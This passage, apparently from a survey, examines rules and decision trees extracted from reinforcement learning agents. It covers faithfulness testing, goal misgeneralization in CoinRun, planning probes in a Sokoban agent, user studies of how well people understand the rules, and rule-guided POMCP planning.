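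If the rules replace the agent, the conflict disappears, because the rules then describe the system that is running. This also makes formal checks worthwhile. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for a simplified version of Pong and checked by computer whether it could ever lose. They found a case where it would, so they made the paddle slightly longer and then proved that the tree never loses in the modified game. The proof would not apply to the original network if that stayed in control.

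### What to measure and report

Someone who runs extracted rules should report return and disagreement together, because either figure alone can hide a serious problem. The following procedure works with an ordinary simulator:

1. Run the agent as people will deploy it, sampling or greedy, and run the rules from the same starting states. Report both average returns, the difference with an interval, and the share of runs that end in failure. After 300 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be about 1%.
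2. Measure disagreement on the states the agent visits and, separately, on the states the rules visit. Use discounted weights for any figure that goes into a return bound.
3. Estimate the cost of the disagreements, using action values or restarts, and inspect the most expensive ones. Include disagreements where the rules did better, because they may reveal faults in the agent.
4. Keep the rules as they were before any editing for return. Give both versions' returns and disagreement rates, with a list of the edits, and use the unedited version to explain the agent.
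5. Count the steps in which a default action or a random choice between derived actions decided what happened. Report fidelity with and without these steps, and then run the rules again with a different default.

Some published comparisons, including the one in *ORCAID*, use the ratio of the rules' return to the agent's. This ratio is easy to misread when returns are negative, whereas the two returns show clearly which did better. On Acrobot, the two-bin rules scored −87.2 and the agent −84.3, which gives a ratio of 1.03 even though the rules did worse.

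The last step matters most when the learned rules often derive no action, as in the 2023 driving study. Suppose a rule agent has a return of 0.8 and uses its default, "forward", in a quarter of its steps. If the return falls to 0.2 when a random action replaces the default, much of the performance depends on a choice that the learned conditions don't explain. In an ordered list, the default is the last clause, so it is easy to mistake for an ordinary learned rule.

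## Testing whether the rules give the agent's reasons

A rule set can match an agent in 99% of states, and earn the same return, while being wrong about why the agent acts as it does. Take the rule "slow down if a pedestrian is near". Someone who reads it might make any of three claims:

- **Recorded states:** in runs like the recorded ones, the agent slows down when a pedestrian is near.
- **Altered states:** if someone added a pedestrian to a scene that had none, the agent would slow down.
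- **Mechanism:** something inside the agent registers the pedestrian, and this makes it slow down.

Traces alone support only the claim about recorded states. Oh and Jin (2026) make a similar point about neural networks in science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Even if a network predicts a natural phenomenon perfectly and people know exactly what it computes, this doesn't establish how the phenomenon works, because the network only had to get the outcomes right. Rules learned from traces also only have to get the agent's actions right, so raising their fidelity from 95% to 100% adds no evidence about the agent's inner workings. Oh and Jin think the missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from interventions on the phenomenon. Intervening on an agent is much easier than intervening on a brain or a climate,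 because people can copy the agent, restart it and put it in any state a simulator can produce.

### Three rules that fit every trace

Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor. In all 200 recorded steps the goal lies to the right, and the agent moves right. Each of these three rules covers every example:

```
move(right).
move(right) :- goal(right).
move(D)     :- goal(D).
```

The first rule has one literal and the others have two, so ILASP returns the first, "move right". Two million more steps of the same kind would not change this result. Preferring the shortest rule is a sensible way to summarise a recording, but a rule's length is not evidence about whether the agent uses it, because the number of literals played no part in the agent's training.

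The rules separate as soon as someone moves or removes the goal:

| Rule | Goal to the right | Goal to the left | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | right | right | right |
| Move right if the goal is to the right | right | no action | no action |
| Move towards the goal | right | left | no action |

If the agent still goes right when the goal is on the left, it has probably learned to ignore the goal. If it goes left, "move right" is wrong, "move towards the goal" still fits, and the new steps can be added to the examples. At a penalty of 1, one step to the left leaves the two rules tied at a score of 2, and a second makes ILASP switch to "move towards the goal".

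The test can't distinguish between rules that predict the same action. If the goal is on the left and is the only green square in the corridor, an agent that goes left might be heading for it because it is green rather than because it is the goal. Ruling this out requires another test with a green square away from the goal.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a real case of this kind. In DistShift, a small grid task, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. A decision tree trained directly as the policy solved the task consistently, but none of its conditions checked for the goal. It kept an empty cell on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoided lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did neural agents trained on the same task.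 A tree retrained with random positions did check for the goal.

The tree was the policy, so reading it was enough to reveal the problem. If rules extracted from a neural agent didn't mention the goal, that would only be a reason to suspect the same problem, because the ILP learner might have left the goal out to shorten a rule.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently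 but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than following the rule "move right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The coin may also have had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

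Training on more varied levels helped, but how much variety was needed depended on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to follow them anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze tasks, including one where a piece of cheese was usually in the corner. With standard training, two of the tasks needed about 10% of the training levels to be ones where the intended goal and the easier substitute led to different behaviour. The third needed about 1%.

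That such levels are rare affects rule extraction too. Two rule sets that differ in only 1% of states can't differ in fidelity by more than one percentage point, since they give the same result everywhere else. If the coin is away from the right end in 1% of the test states, "move right" and "move towards the coin" will have almost the same fidelity, whichever rule the agent follows.

### Agents that rely on an unexpected cue

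Some Pong agents pursue the right goal but watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball is above 99%. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the researchers noticed the problem in a readable agent whose decision tree compared the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary neural agents dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, the objects one would expect.

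Hiding an object is a rather crude test, since a network may fail only because it has never seen a screen without that object. A less disruptive test keeps the opponent visible but holds it still while the ball travels towards the agent. The researchers also removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained the agent. It then played well with the opponent visible or hidden, so the task doesn't require watching the opponent.

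*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to other Atari games by editing the game's memory while it ran. Most of the changes made the game easier. In Freeway, for example, one change stopped all the cars that the chicken must avoid as it crosses the road. Even the best neural agent lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 altered games. About 130 people also played, each after training for 10 to 15 minutes on one original game, and their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Agents that used decision trees over objects did better than the neural agents, losing less than 30% of their performance in nine games.

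Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games partly because most agents did worse on the altered versions, so ten out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents rely on such shortcuts. A lower score also shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. Identifying what it depended on requires smaller changes to the game and a record of the agent's actions.

### What a rule about the current state leaves out

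Even a rule with the right conditions may leave out much of what determines the agent's behaviour. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian and waits three more steps after the pedestrian disappears behind a van. The atoms in those three steps describe an empty road, so rules learned from single steps, like those of Veronese and colleagues, can't express "wait because there was a pedestrian a moment ago" unless the feature map includes that fact. The rules also can't predict how long the car will wait, although some ILP methods learn how long an action persists.

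Rules learned from an agent's most probable actions also leave out its randomness. A reader of the rule "brake if a pedestrian is near" would expect the agent to brake every time, even if it brakes with a probability of only 0.51.

The rules also leave out the future rewards that make an action worthwhile. A car may slow down at crossings because its training penalised collisions there or because it penalised speeding there. Querying the trained agent can't show which, because its network normally receives no rewards after training. Someone would have to train new agents with one of the penalties removed, and the results would be evidence about the training process more than about the original agent.

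The agent's value estimates may not show its reasons. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the actor kept going right. If it had been pursuing the states the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

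### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent may also choose its next move as part of a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its network had a memory and performed three rounds of computation for each move.

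The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. They did far better than probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed much of the agent's future route.

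The next experiment held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The board didn't change, but the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those rounds. The agent also solved more puzzles than it did without the wait. Since the starting boards were the same in both cases, the agent must sometimes choose different moves on the same board depending on how long it has been computing, and a rule about the board alone can't reproduce both choices.

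To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. They then changed the network's activity g at selected squares by adding the vector w that a probe had learned for a particular prediction:

$$g' = g + w.$$

They added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the direction leading along the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

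| Network layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the size of the probe vectors' advantage is uncertain in some cells. But the probe vectors did better in every layer, and the agent completed whole levels by the route the researchers had chosen. This is strong evidence that the network used the plans and didn't merely contain information about its future moves.

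The evidence that the agent searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets is weaker because it rests mostly on pictures of individual plans. The network's layout also matched the board square by square, which made the plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

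An ILP learner could still find rules for this agent, such as "push the box right if there is a target to its right". Such a rule might match many of the agent's moves, but a reader would not learn from it that the agent had already chosen a route and might have rejected a shorter one that didn't work.

### How to test a rule set

Four tests can check the rules against more than the recorded states. The first two need a simulator and an agent that people can query, and the last also needs access to the agent's network.

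1. **Change one fact and query the agent.** Write down what each candidate rule predicts, change the scene in the simulator, and run the feature map again to check that only the intended atoms changed. If the agent has memory, replay the same earlier observations first. This differs from scrambling the constants in the atoms because the agent itself receives the altered scene.

Changes to things that no rule mentions provide a useful comparison. For example, an agent might brake in 95 of 100 scenes with a pedestrian, in 20 of those scenes when the pedestrian is removed, and in 90 when a parked bicycle is removed instead. This would be good evidence that the pedestrian affects braking. If braking fell to 20 scenes in both cases, the agent might be reacting to anything unfamiliar in the altered scenes.

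2. **Search for states where equally good rule sets disagree.** Forbid one of the learned rules and run the search again to find rivals that fit about as well. Then generate many states, keep those where the rivals predict different actions, and query the agent there. With eight rivals and states that split them evenly, three queries could be enough to leave one. Add the agent's answers to the examples and relearn the rules.

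Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a related search during training, looking for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This usually prevented goal misgeneralization with a smaller proportion of revealing levels than standard training needed. When the training set had no such levels, the search worked only if it could create them by editing other levels. Similarly, a search for disagreements can't distinguish the rules in the corridor unless it moves the goal.

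3. **Relearn the rules from new runs.** Count how often each condition comes back, and use semantic distance to check whether differently worded rule sets derive the same actions. A condition that appears in only six of 20 rule sets may be an accident of the sample. A stable rule can still be wrong, however. Every sample from the corridor gives "move right", because the goal is on the right in all of them.

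4. **Compare the rules with probes of the network.** For each important condition, train a probe to read it from the network, and compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input. Then change the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did, and see whether the action changes as the rule predicts.

The probes also need testing on altered states. In ordinary Pong, a probe for the ball's height could succeed by reading the network's representation of the opponent's paddle, which would seem to confirm a false rule about the ball.

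Changing facts in a state and searching for cases where the rules and the agent disagree can support a claim about how the agent acts in altered states, but only for the kinds of change tested. If the agent brakes whenever someone adds a pedestrian, it responds to pedestrians, but it might do so through a plan, a memory or a direct reaction. Evidence about which mechanism it uses has to come mainly from the network itself.

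### Are explanations made after training bound to be unfaithful?

Some critics think that no amount of testing can make explanations of this kind trustworthy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it. Rudin recommends building readable models from the start, and notes that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

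An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a policy and still be useful, contrary to the argument from perfect faithfulness. A policy stored as a table of 16,944 states is unreadable, but a list of nine clauses might give the same action in every state. Rudin would answer that such a policy was interpretable all along, but somebody would still have had to find the nine clauses before anyone could read it.

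Rudin's other argument is harder to answer because it applies even when the predictions match. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that used only those two could produce similar predictions. Rudin therefore suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This would also be a fair name for rules that have been compared only with recorded traces.

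One reply is that an approximation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match the process behind the experts' judgments either. It argues that explanations can give users a functional understanding of a system, including how its output would change if the input changed. For an agent, this means understanding how its actions would change in altered states, so the defence works only for rules that have passed tests on such states.

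*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where an explanation differs from the model. Meeting this condition answers much of Rudin's 90% argument. Suppose a rule set is wrong in 100 of 1,000 states, and 90 of these errors are among the 120 states with a pedestrian within two cells. The rules are then wrong in only about 1% of the other 880 states. A reader who knows this can use the rules when no pedestrian is that close and ignore them otherwise, though they would be no use for auditing pedestrian safety.

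Another reply is to run the rules in the agent's place, as *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proposes, so that the rules offered as an explanation also choose the actions. The reasons may still be incomplete if a neural network supplies the atoms, or if computing a predicate involves a path search that the rules don't show. Taking this approach also means accepting most of Rudin's argument, since a readable model then makes the decisions.

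The performance lost by replacing the agent depends on the task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports that decision trees extracted from neural agents did almost as well as the agents on the DoorKey grid task, scoring 0.961 against 0.963. On LunarLander, the neural agents scored 241 and the extracted trees −150. Trees trained directly scored −57, which was better than the extracted trees but still far worse than the neural agents.

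Replacing the original agent with a rule-based one also can't explain what the original has already done. If a car driven by a neural network hit someone, investigators would need to know why that network failed to brake. They would have to reconstruct the scene, change one fact at a time, and run the original network on each version.

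## Testing whether people understand the agent better

Rules can pass every test against the agent and still be useless to the people who read them. Cropper and Dumančić write that logic programs "can be easily read by humans", which is the usual view in the field. Researchers can test this for a particular rule set by giving the rules to one group of people but not to another, then comparing how well the groups predict the agent's actions in new states or how well they do the task themselves.

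The two comparisons can give different results. If an agent has faults, someone who learns accurate rules will predict its mistakes but do badly at the task by copying them. Prediction matters more when the rules are meant to explain the agent.

### Why length is a poor guide

Most studies report the number of rules or conditions without testing whether people understand them. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured comprehension directly, as people's average accuracy in applying a program to new cases after studying it briefly. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had passed a Prolog course worked through four programs about family relations. The relation being defined was called p, so its name gave no hint of its meaning. The program for "ancestor" used four rules to make p(X,Y) true if X was the father or mother of Y,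 or the father or mother of some Z for whom p(Z,Y) was true.

Each student saw two of the four programs with a helper predicate for "parent" and two without it. The scores below combine both versions.

| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 |
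| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

People scored highest on the great-grandparent program, which had as many as eight rules. The ancestor program was hardest, probably because it refers to itself and the reader has to apply it repeatedly. Everyone also saw it last, so tiredness may have lowered its score. Shortening the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three raised scores in only one condition, and the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

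Familiar names made more difference. Students who saw q1 and q2 in place of "father" and "mother" found the programs harder, although the number of rules and conditions was the same. Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by other researchers that compared ordered and unordered rules. Although ordered lists are often shorter, people answered questions about the unordered rules faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate when describing in words what those rules picked out.

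In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two proxy measures that are closer to what a reader does. They rewrite each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out. The time a computer needs to choose an action then represents the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. These two kinds of effort can differ greatly for a decision tree, because a reader follows only one branch to work out a decision.

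Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies by imitating neural agents. On simple control tasks, trees looked more readable than neural networks when judged by running time, but some networks looked more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their method, because earlier user studies had favoured trees while a theoretical argument favoured small networks over deep trees. But when two measures disagree, one of them is likely to match whatever people already believe. Running time might have shown that the ancestor program is difficult, since it takes more steps to apply than its length suggests. Size in bytes would get the effect of names backwards, because replacing "father" with "q1" makes a program smaller and would therefore make it count as more readable.

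### Learned rules that helped and harmed

The second experiment by Muggleton and colleagues tested whether learned rules could teach people something they couldn't work out from examples. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as fictitious chemistry, and an ILP system called Metagol learned four rules for it. Twenty-two students with a background in Prolog and logic studied the examples and tried to find the rules themselves, but only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test, and 5.24 on a similar test once they had Metagol's rules. The researchers present this as the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong standard.

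Practice can't explain most of the gain, because another 21 students who received the rules straight away averaged 4.33 on their first attempt. But the low starting score exaggerates the gain. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held, so guessing on those alone would give an average score of 2.5. The students who averaged 1.76 probably answered "don't know" to many questions or settled on a wrong rule.

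Correct rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players win by capturing a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. The researchers think this was partly because adults already played it well.

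A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Put into words, its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line with the third place free.

Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine with the correct answers shown, and then answered 15 more. During practice, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 online participants, 29 in each group, whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. The group with explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but its scores on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

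A standard correction for testing three kinds of position lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The harm meets that threshold but the benefit doesn't, so the study is better evidence that explanations can harm than that they can help. A separate student sample had only nine people in its main analysis, two of whom received no explanations, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

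Ai and colleagues explain the results by a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns learning. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, they estimate that the online group could take in about two clauses and the students about four. They express this limit as the number of programs a learner would have to search through,

$$B = m^n p^{(1+j)n},$$

where n is the number of clauses, m the number of clause templates, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. With four templates, two predicates and two conditions, two clauses give 1,024 possible programs and four give about a million. The three-move strategy needs seven clauses, which give about 34 billion. People who learn only part of such a strategy may apply that part wrongly and do worse than they would by their own judgement.

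The other limit is that applying a rule has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule amounts to "make the move that wins", which players would look for anyway, so it couldn't help them.

The estimates of two and four clauses come from the experiment they are meant to explain, so they need testing on new people and games. They also apply to rules that people have to remember, whereas the students in the family-relations experiment saw each program again with the questions. An engineer with the rules on a screen can probably cope with more clauses than a driver who read them last week.

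Neither paper tested rules extracted from a neural agent. Metagol learned from the chemistry examples and MIPlain from playing the game, and both sets of rules were correct, so anyone who applied them properly got the right answer. Extracted rules are usually approximations. Suppose an agent has two actions, the rules match its choice in 70% of states, and a reader applies them correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader correctly predicts the agent's action in 66% of states (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

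### Studies with reinforcement learning agents

Qian and colleagues tested 50 people on a decision tree extracted from a neural Ms. Pac-Man agent. Participants worked out the tree's action in four states and then rated their trust in the tree. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the agent's, so the test measured only whether people could follow the tree. The tree's conditions refer to numbered outputs of a neural network, such as "feature 13", which have no stated meaning. Someone could therefore trace every branch correctly without learning what the agent responds to in the game.

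The paper doesn't describe a control group without the tree, and it presents the results only in charts. The study materials are also inconsistent. The questions list values in the hundreds and thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with feature 13 and the worked examples have values below 13. Participants may therefore have seen a different tree from the printed one.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation because its instructions ask participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 40 people compared explanations from two language-model agents and preferred those from the agent built around explicit rules. Participants did not have to predict anything, so the result shows only which explanations they preferred.

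In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) show why asking people which explanations they prefer is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand the agent. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

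| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% |

None of these explanations was a rule set, but the description of the next action gives much the same information as a rule applied to a single state. People given that description were right less often the more confident they felt. For all four explanations, how well people thought they understood did not correlate with their accuracy.

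### The dispute over measures without users

Veronese and colleagues object that user studies vary between audiences and are hard to scale. They compared rules from successive stages of training, and a user study would have needed new participants at every stage, because people who had read the earlier rules would already know something about the agent. *XRL-Bench* (2024) adds that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying too much on their judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive. Readers might well prefer a false rule to a true one because it is shorter.

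Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explanations are for people, so researchers must test them on their intended users. They share the distrust of opinions, which can change with the wording of a question or the mix of respondents. They propose measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as how often they correctly predict the agent's next action. A count of correct predictions is as objective as a fidelity score. It also addresses the worry about persuasion, because readers who believe a false rule will make wrong predictions.

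Cost is still a good reason to use measures that don't involve users for frequent comparisons. Differences between audiences are a weaker reason. If engineers can use seven clauses and drivers only two, the designers of an explanation need to know that, and a single score would hide it. The 2026 measures can't show whether people can follow the rules, since a list of 300 clauses that nobody could follow might still have a perfect activation rate. They are useful for rejecting rules that don't match the agent, but showing that the remaining rules help people understand it requires evidence from readers. Veronese and colleagues name user-centred evaluation as future work.

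### A small study

For the car at the junction, which can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, a modest study could work as follows:

1. Recruit 72 people like the intended readers, such as test engineers who had no part in writing the predicates, and assign them at random to two groups of 36. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Decide in advance whom to exclude.
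2. Show both groups the same 20 recorded scenes with the agent's actions, and allow the same total time. Give the rules to one group only. The control group needs the scenes because Michie's standard compares the rules with what people can learn from examples alone.
3. Show 40 scenes from new runs and ask what the agent will do next. Score the answers against the agent, not the rules. Gyevnar and Towers warn that next actions can be easy to guess, so include enough scenes with each action. Also include extra scenes where the rules and the agent disagree, and weight the results back to their normal frequency.
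4. In a few more scenes, ask which of several changes would alter the agent's action, such as removing the crossing vehicle. Run the agent on each changed scene to find the answer.
5. After every prediction, ask how likely the participant thinks it is to be right. Compare average confidence with accuracy, separately for scenes where the rules match the agent and scenes where they don't.

Invented results show why the last comparison matters:

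| Group | Accuracy where rules match | Accuracy where they don't | Confidence where they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Scenes and rules | 85% | 25% | 86% |

If the rules match the agent in 80% of states, people given the rules predict its actions correctly 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group. The rules help overall, but in states where they are wrong, people given them are only 25% accurate despite being 86% confident. If the rules matched the agent in only half of all states, people given them would score 55% and the control group 57.5%. The rules improve predictions only when they match the agent in more than about 55% of states.

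A third group could receive plausible but false rules of the same length. If this group were as confident as the people who read the real rules, any rules would probably be enough to make people confident. The researchers could then add a list of states where the real rules are known to disagree with the agent, and repeat the test with new participants to see whether confidence drops in those states.

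## Using the rules to guide a planner or a learning agent

Extracted rules can also help a planner or a learning agent choose its actions. In this soft guidance, the rules mark some actions as promising, and the agent tries these more often without ruling out the others. If a rule is wrong, the agent wastes effort on a poor action, but with enough time it can still find the best one. The work began with POMCP, the planner used in the rocksample runs, which chooses each action by simulating many possible futures.

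### From a belief to atoms

In rocksample, the agent knows where the rocks are but not which of them are valuable. POMCP represents the agent's belief as a large collection of possible states, called particles. If rock 1 is valuable in 50 of 100 particles, the feature map counts those 50 and produces the atom guess(1,50).

The agent then checks the rock with a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the reading is "valuable". About 40 of the 50 particles in which the rock is valuable would have produced this reading, and so would about 10 of the others. POMCP keeps only the particles that match the reading. Rock 1 is valuable in about 40 of the 50 particles it keeps, so the atom becomes guess(1,80).

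Mazzi and colleagues rounded these probabilities down to multiples of ten, because finer steps could slow the logic solver. During a simulation, the planner updates the agent's position but leaves the probabilities at their starting values. A rule for checking uncertain rocks can therefore suggest the same check again after the planner has simulated it.

### How a rule becomes a preference

In each simulation, POMCP picks the action a with the highest value of

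$$V(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$

V(h,a) is the average simulated return of action a after history h, N(h) is the number of simulations from h, and N(h,a) is the number of those that tried a. The constant c controls exploration. The second term grows while an action goes untried, so the planner eventually tries it again.

Mazzi and colleagues started every suggested action with ten imaginary simulations, each with a return of c, regardless of how reliable the rule behind the suggestion was. If c is 20 but the action really returns 5 on average, its estimated value is 12.5 after 10 real simulations, 6.5 after 90 and 5.15 after 990, so the effect of the bad suggestion fades.

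In their 2024 study, Meli and colleagues added a preference that does depend on reliability. When a simulation leaves the part of the tree that POMCP has explored, the planner normally picks random actions from there on, which is called a rollout. In the new version, a suggested action gets a weight equal to its rule's coverage, and every other action gets the lowest coverage of any rule. One learned rule was:

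```
check(R) :- target(R), not sampled(R), guess(R,V), V <= 50.
```

One rule suggests checking the target rock if the chance that the rock is valuable is at most 50%. This rule had a coverage of 85%, and the rule for moving east had the lowest coverage, 57%. With four rocks there are ten actions. If the rules suggest only one check, that check has a weight of 0.85 and the other nine actions have a weight of 0.57 each, so the probability of choosing the check is 0.85/(0.85 + 9 × 0.57), or 14.2%.

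| Only suggested action | Coverage | Its probability | Each other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| check one rock | 85% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| sample | 65% | 11.2% | 9.9% |
| east | 57% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A random choice would give each action a 10% probability, so the preference is slight, and there is none for east. Slight preferences can still accumulate over the many choices in a rollout.

Coverage is also a doubtful measure of confidence. The team had 8,487 examples for each action, one per step, from 492 runs. Each run contains at most one exit, so an empty rule set, which never suggests exiting, would cover at least 94% of the examples for exit. The learned exit rules covered 84%. Unless the team calculated this figure differently, the learned rules had a lower confidence score than an empty rule set would.

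### Gains and costs in POMCP

Mazzi and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 runs in each of two tasks and learned rules from the runs with at least average return. In rocksample, the rules raised the return by up to 15–20% on the 12 by 12 training grid and nearly doubled it on a 24 by 24 grid. They made little difference with 2,048 or fewer simulations per step.

In the other task, Battery, a robot follows a path with charging stations and must reach the end before its battery runs out. The team had about 29,600 examples and learned this rule:

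```
recharge :- at_station, guess(L,V), L <= 7, V >= 30,
            dist_next(D), D >= 2.
```

Mazzi and colleagues take the rule to mean recharging when the battery level is probably 7 or lower and the next station isn't close. But they define guess(L,V) as the probability that the level is *at least* L. The level is certain to be at least 0, so guess(0,100) always satisfies the condition. Taken literally, the rule suggests recharging even when the battery is full.

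The rule for checking the battery has the same problem, and the team notes that the rule for advancing always applies. The robot has only these three actions, so the rules do little to favor one over another. Using the rules had no significant effect on the 35-step paths used for training, but raised the return by up to 20% on 75-step paths.

Both planners in the 2023 rocksample comparison used a handwritten heuristic in their rollouts. In 2024, Meli and colleagues replaced it with the learned rules. POMCP then needed only 1,024 simulations per step to match the return it had reached with 32,768 and no rules, which cut the time per step from about 1 second to 0.1. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 rocks, the return was 9.83 without rules, 13.99 with the learned rules and 16.32 with the handwritten heuristic. Planning took about 34 seconds per step with the heuristic, compared with 16 with the learned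 rules.

The rules didn't help POMCP in Pocman, a version of Pac-Man where the player can detect only nearby ghosts and food. The team learned one rule from 43,055 examples, for moving where there is no wall and a ghost is unlikely to be near. Because it was the only rule, its 98% coverage was also the lowest, so the formula gave all four directions equal weight in rollouts. The equal weights can't be the whole explanation, because the handwritten heuristic didn't help either.

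Calling a logic solver during the search is slow. In the 2023 study, it raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 5.53 seconds. When the team instead wrote the rules directly into the planner's code, a whole run took about 20 seconds, compared with 18 for the plain planner.

### Tests with poor rules

To test the effect of bad rules, Meli and colleagues learned a second set from runs with only 1,024 simulations per step. These rules based the choice of target on distance alone and favoured leaving after sampling a quarter of the rocks. With soft guidance from these rules, POMCP did nearly as well as without rules. When the researchers assigned zero probability in rollouts to actions the rules did not suggest, the return fell sharply.

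POMCP is guaranteed to find the best action only with an unlimited number of simulations. On larger grids, the poor rules lowered the return somewhat even with soft guidance. In the 2023 study, rules from below-average runs, or from a planner with fewer simulations, lowered the return by up to 14% on grids smaller than 18 by 18 but raised it by about 50% at 24 by 24.

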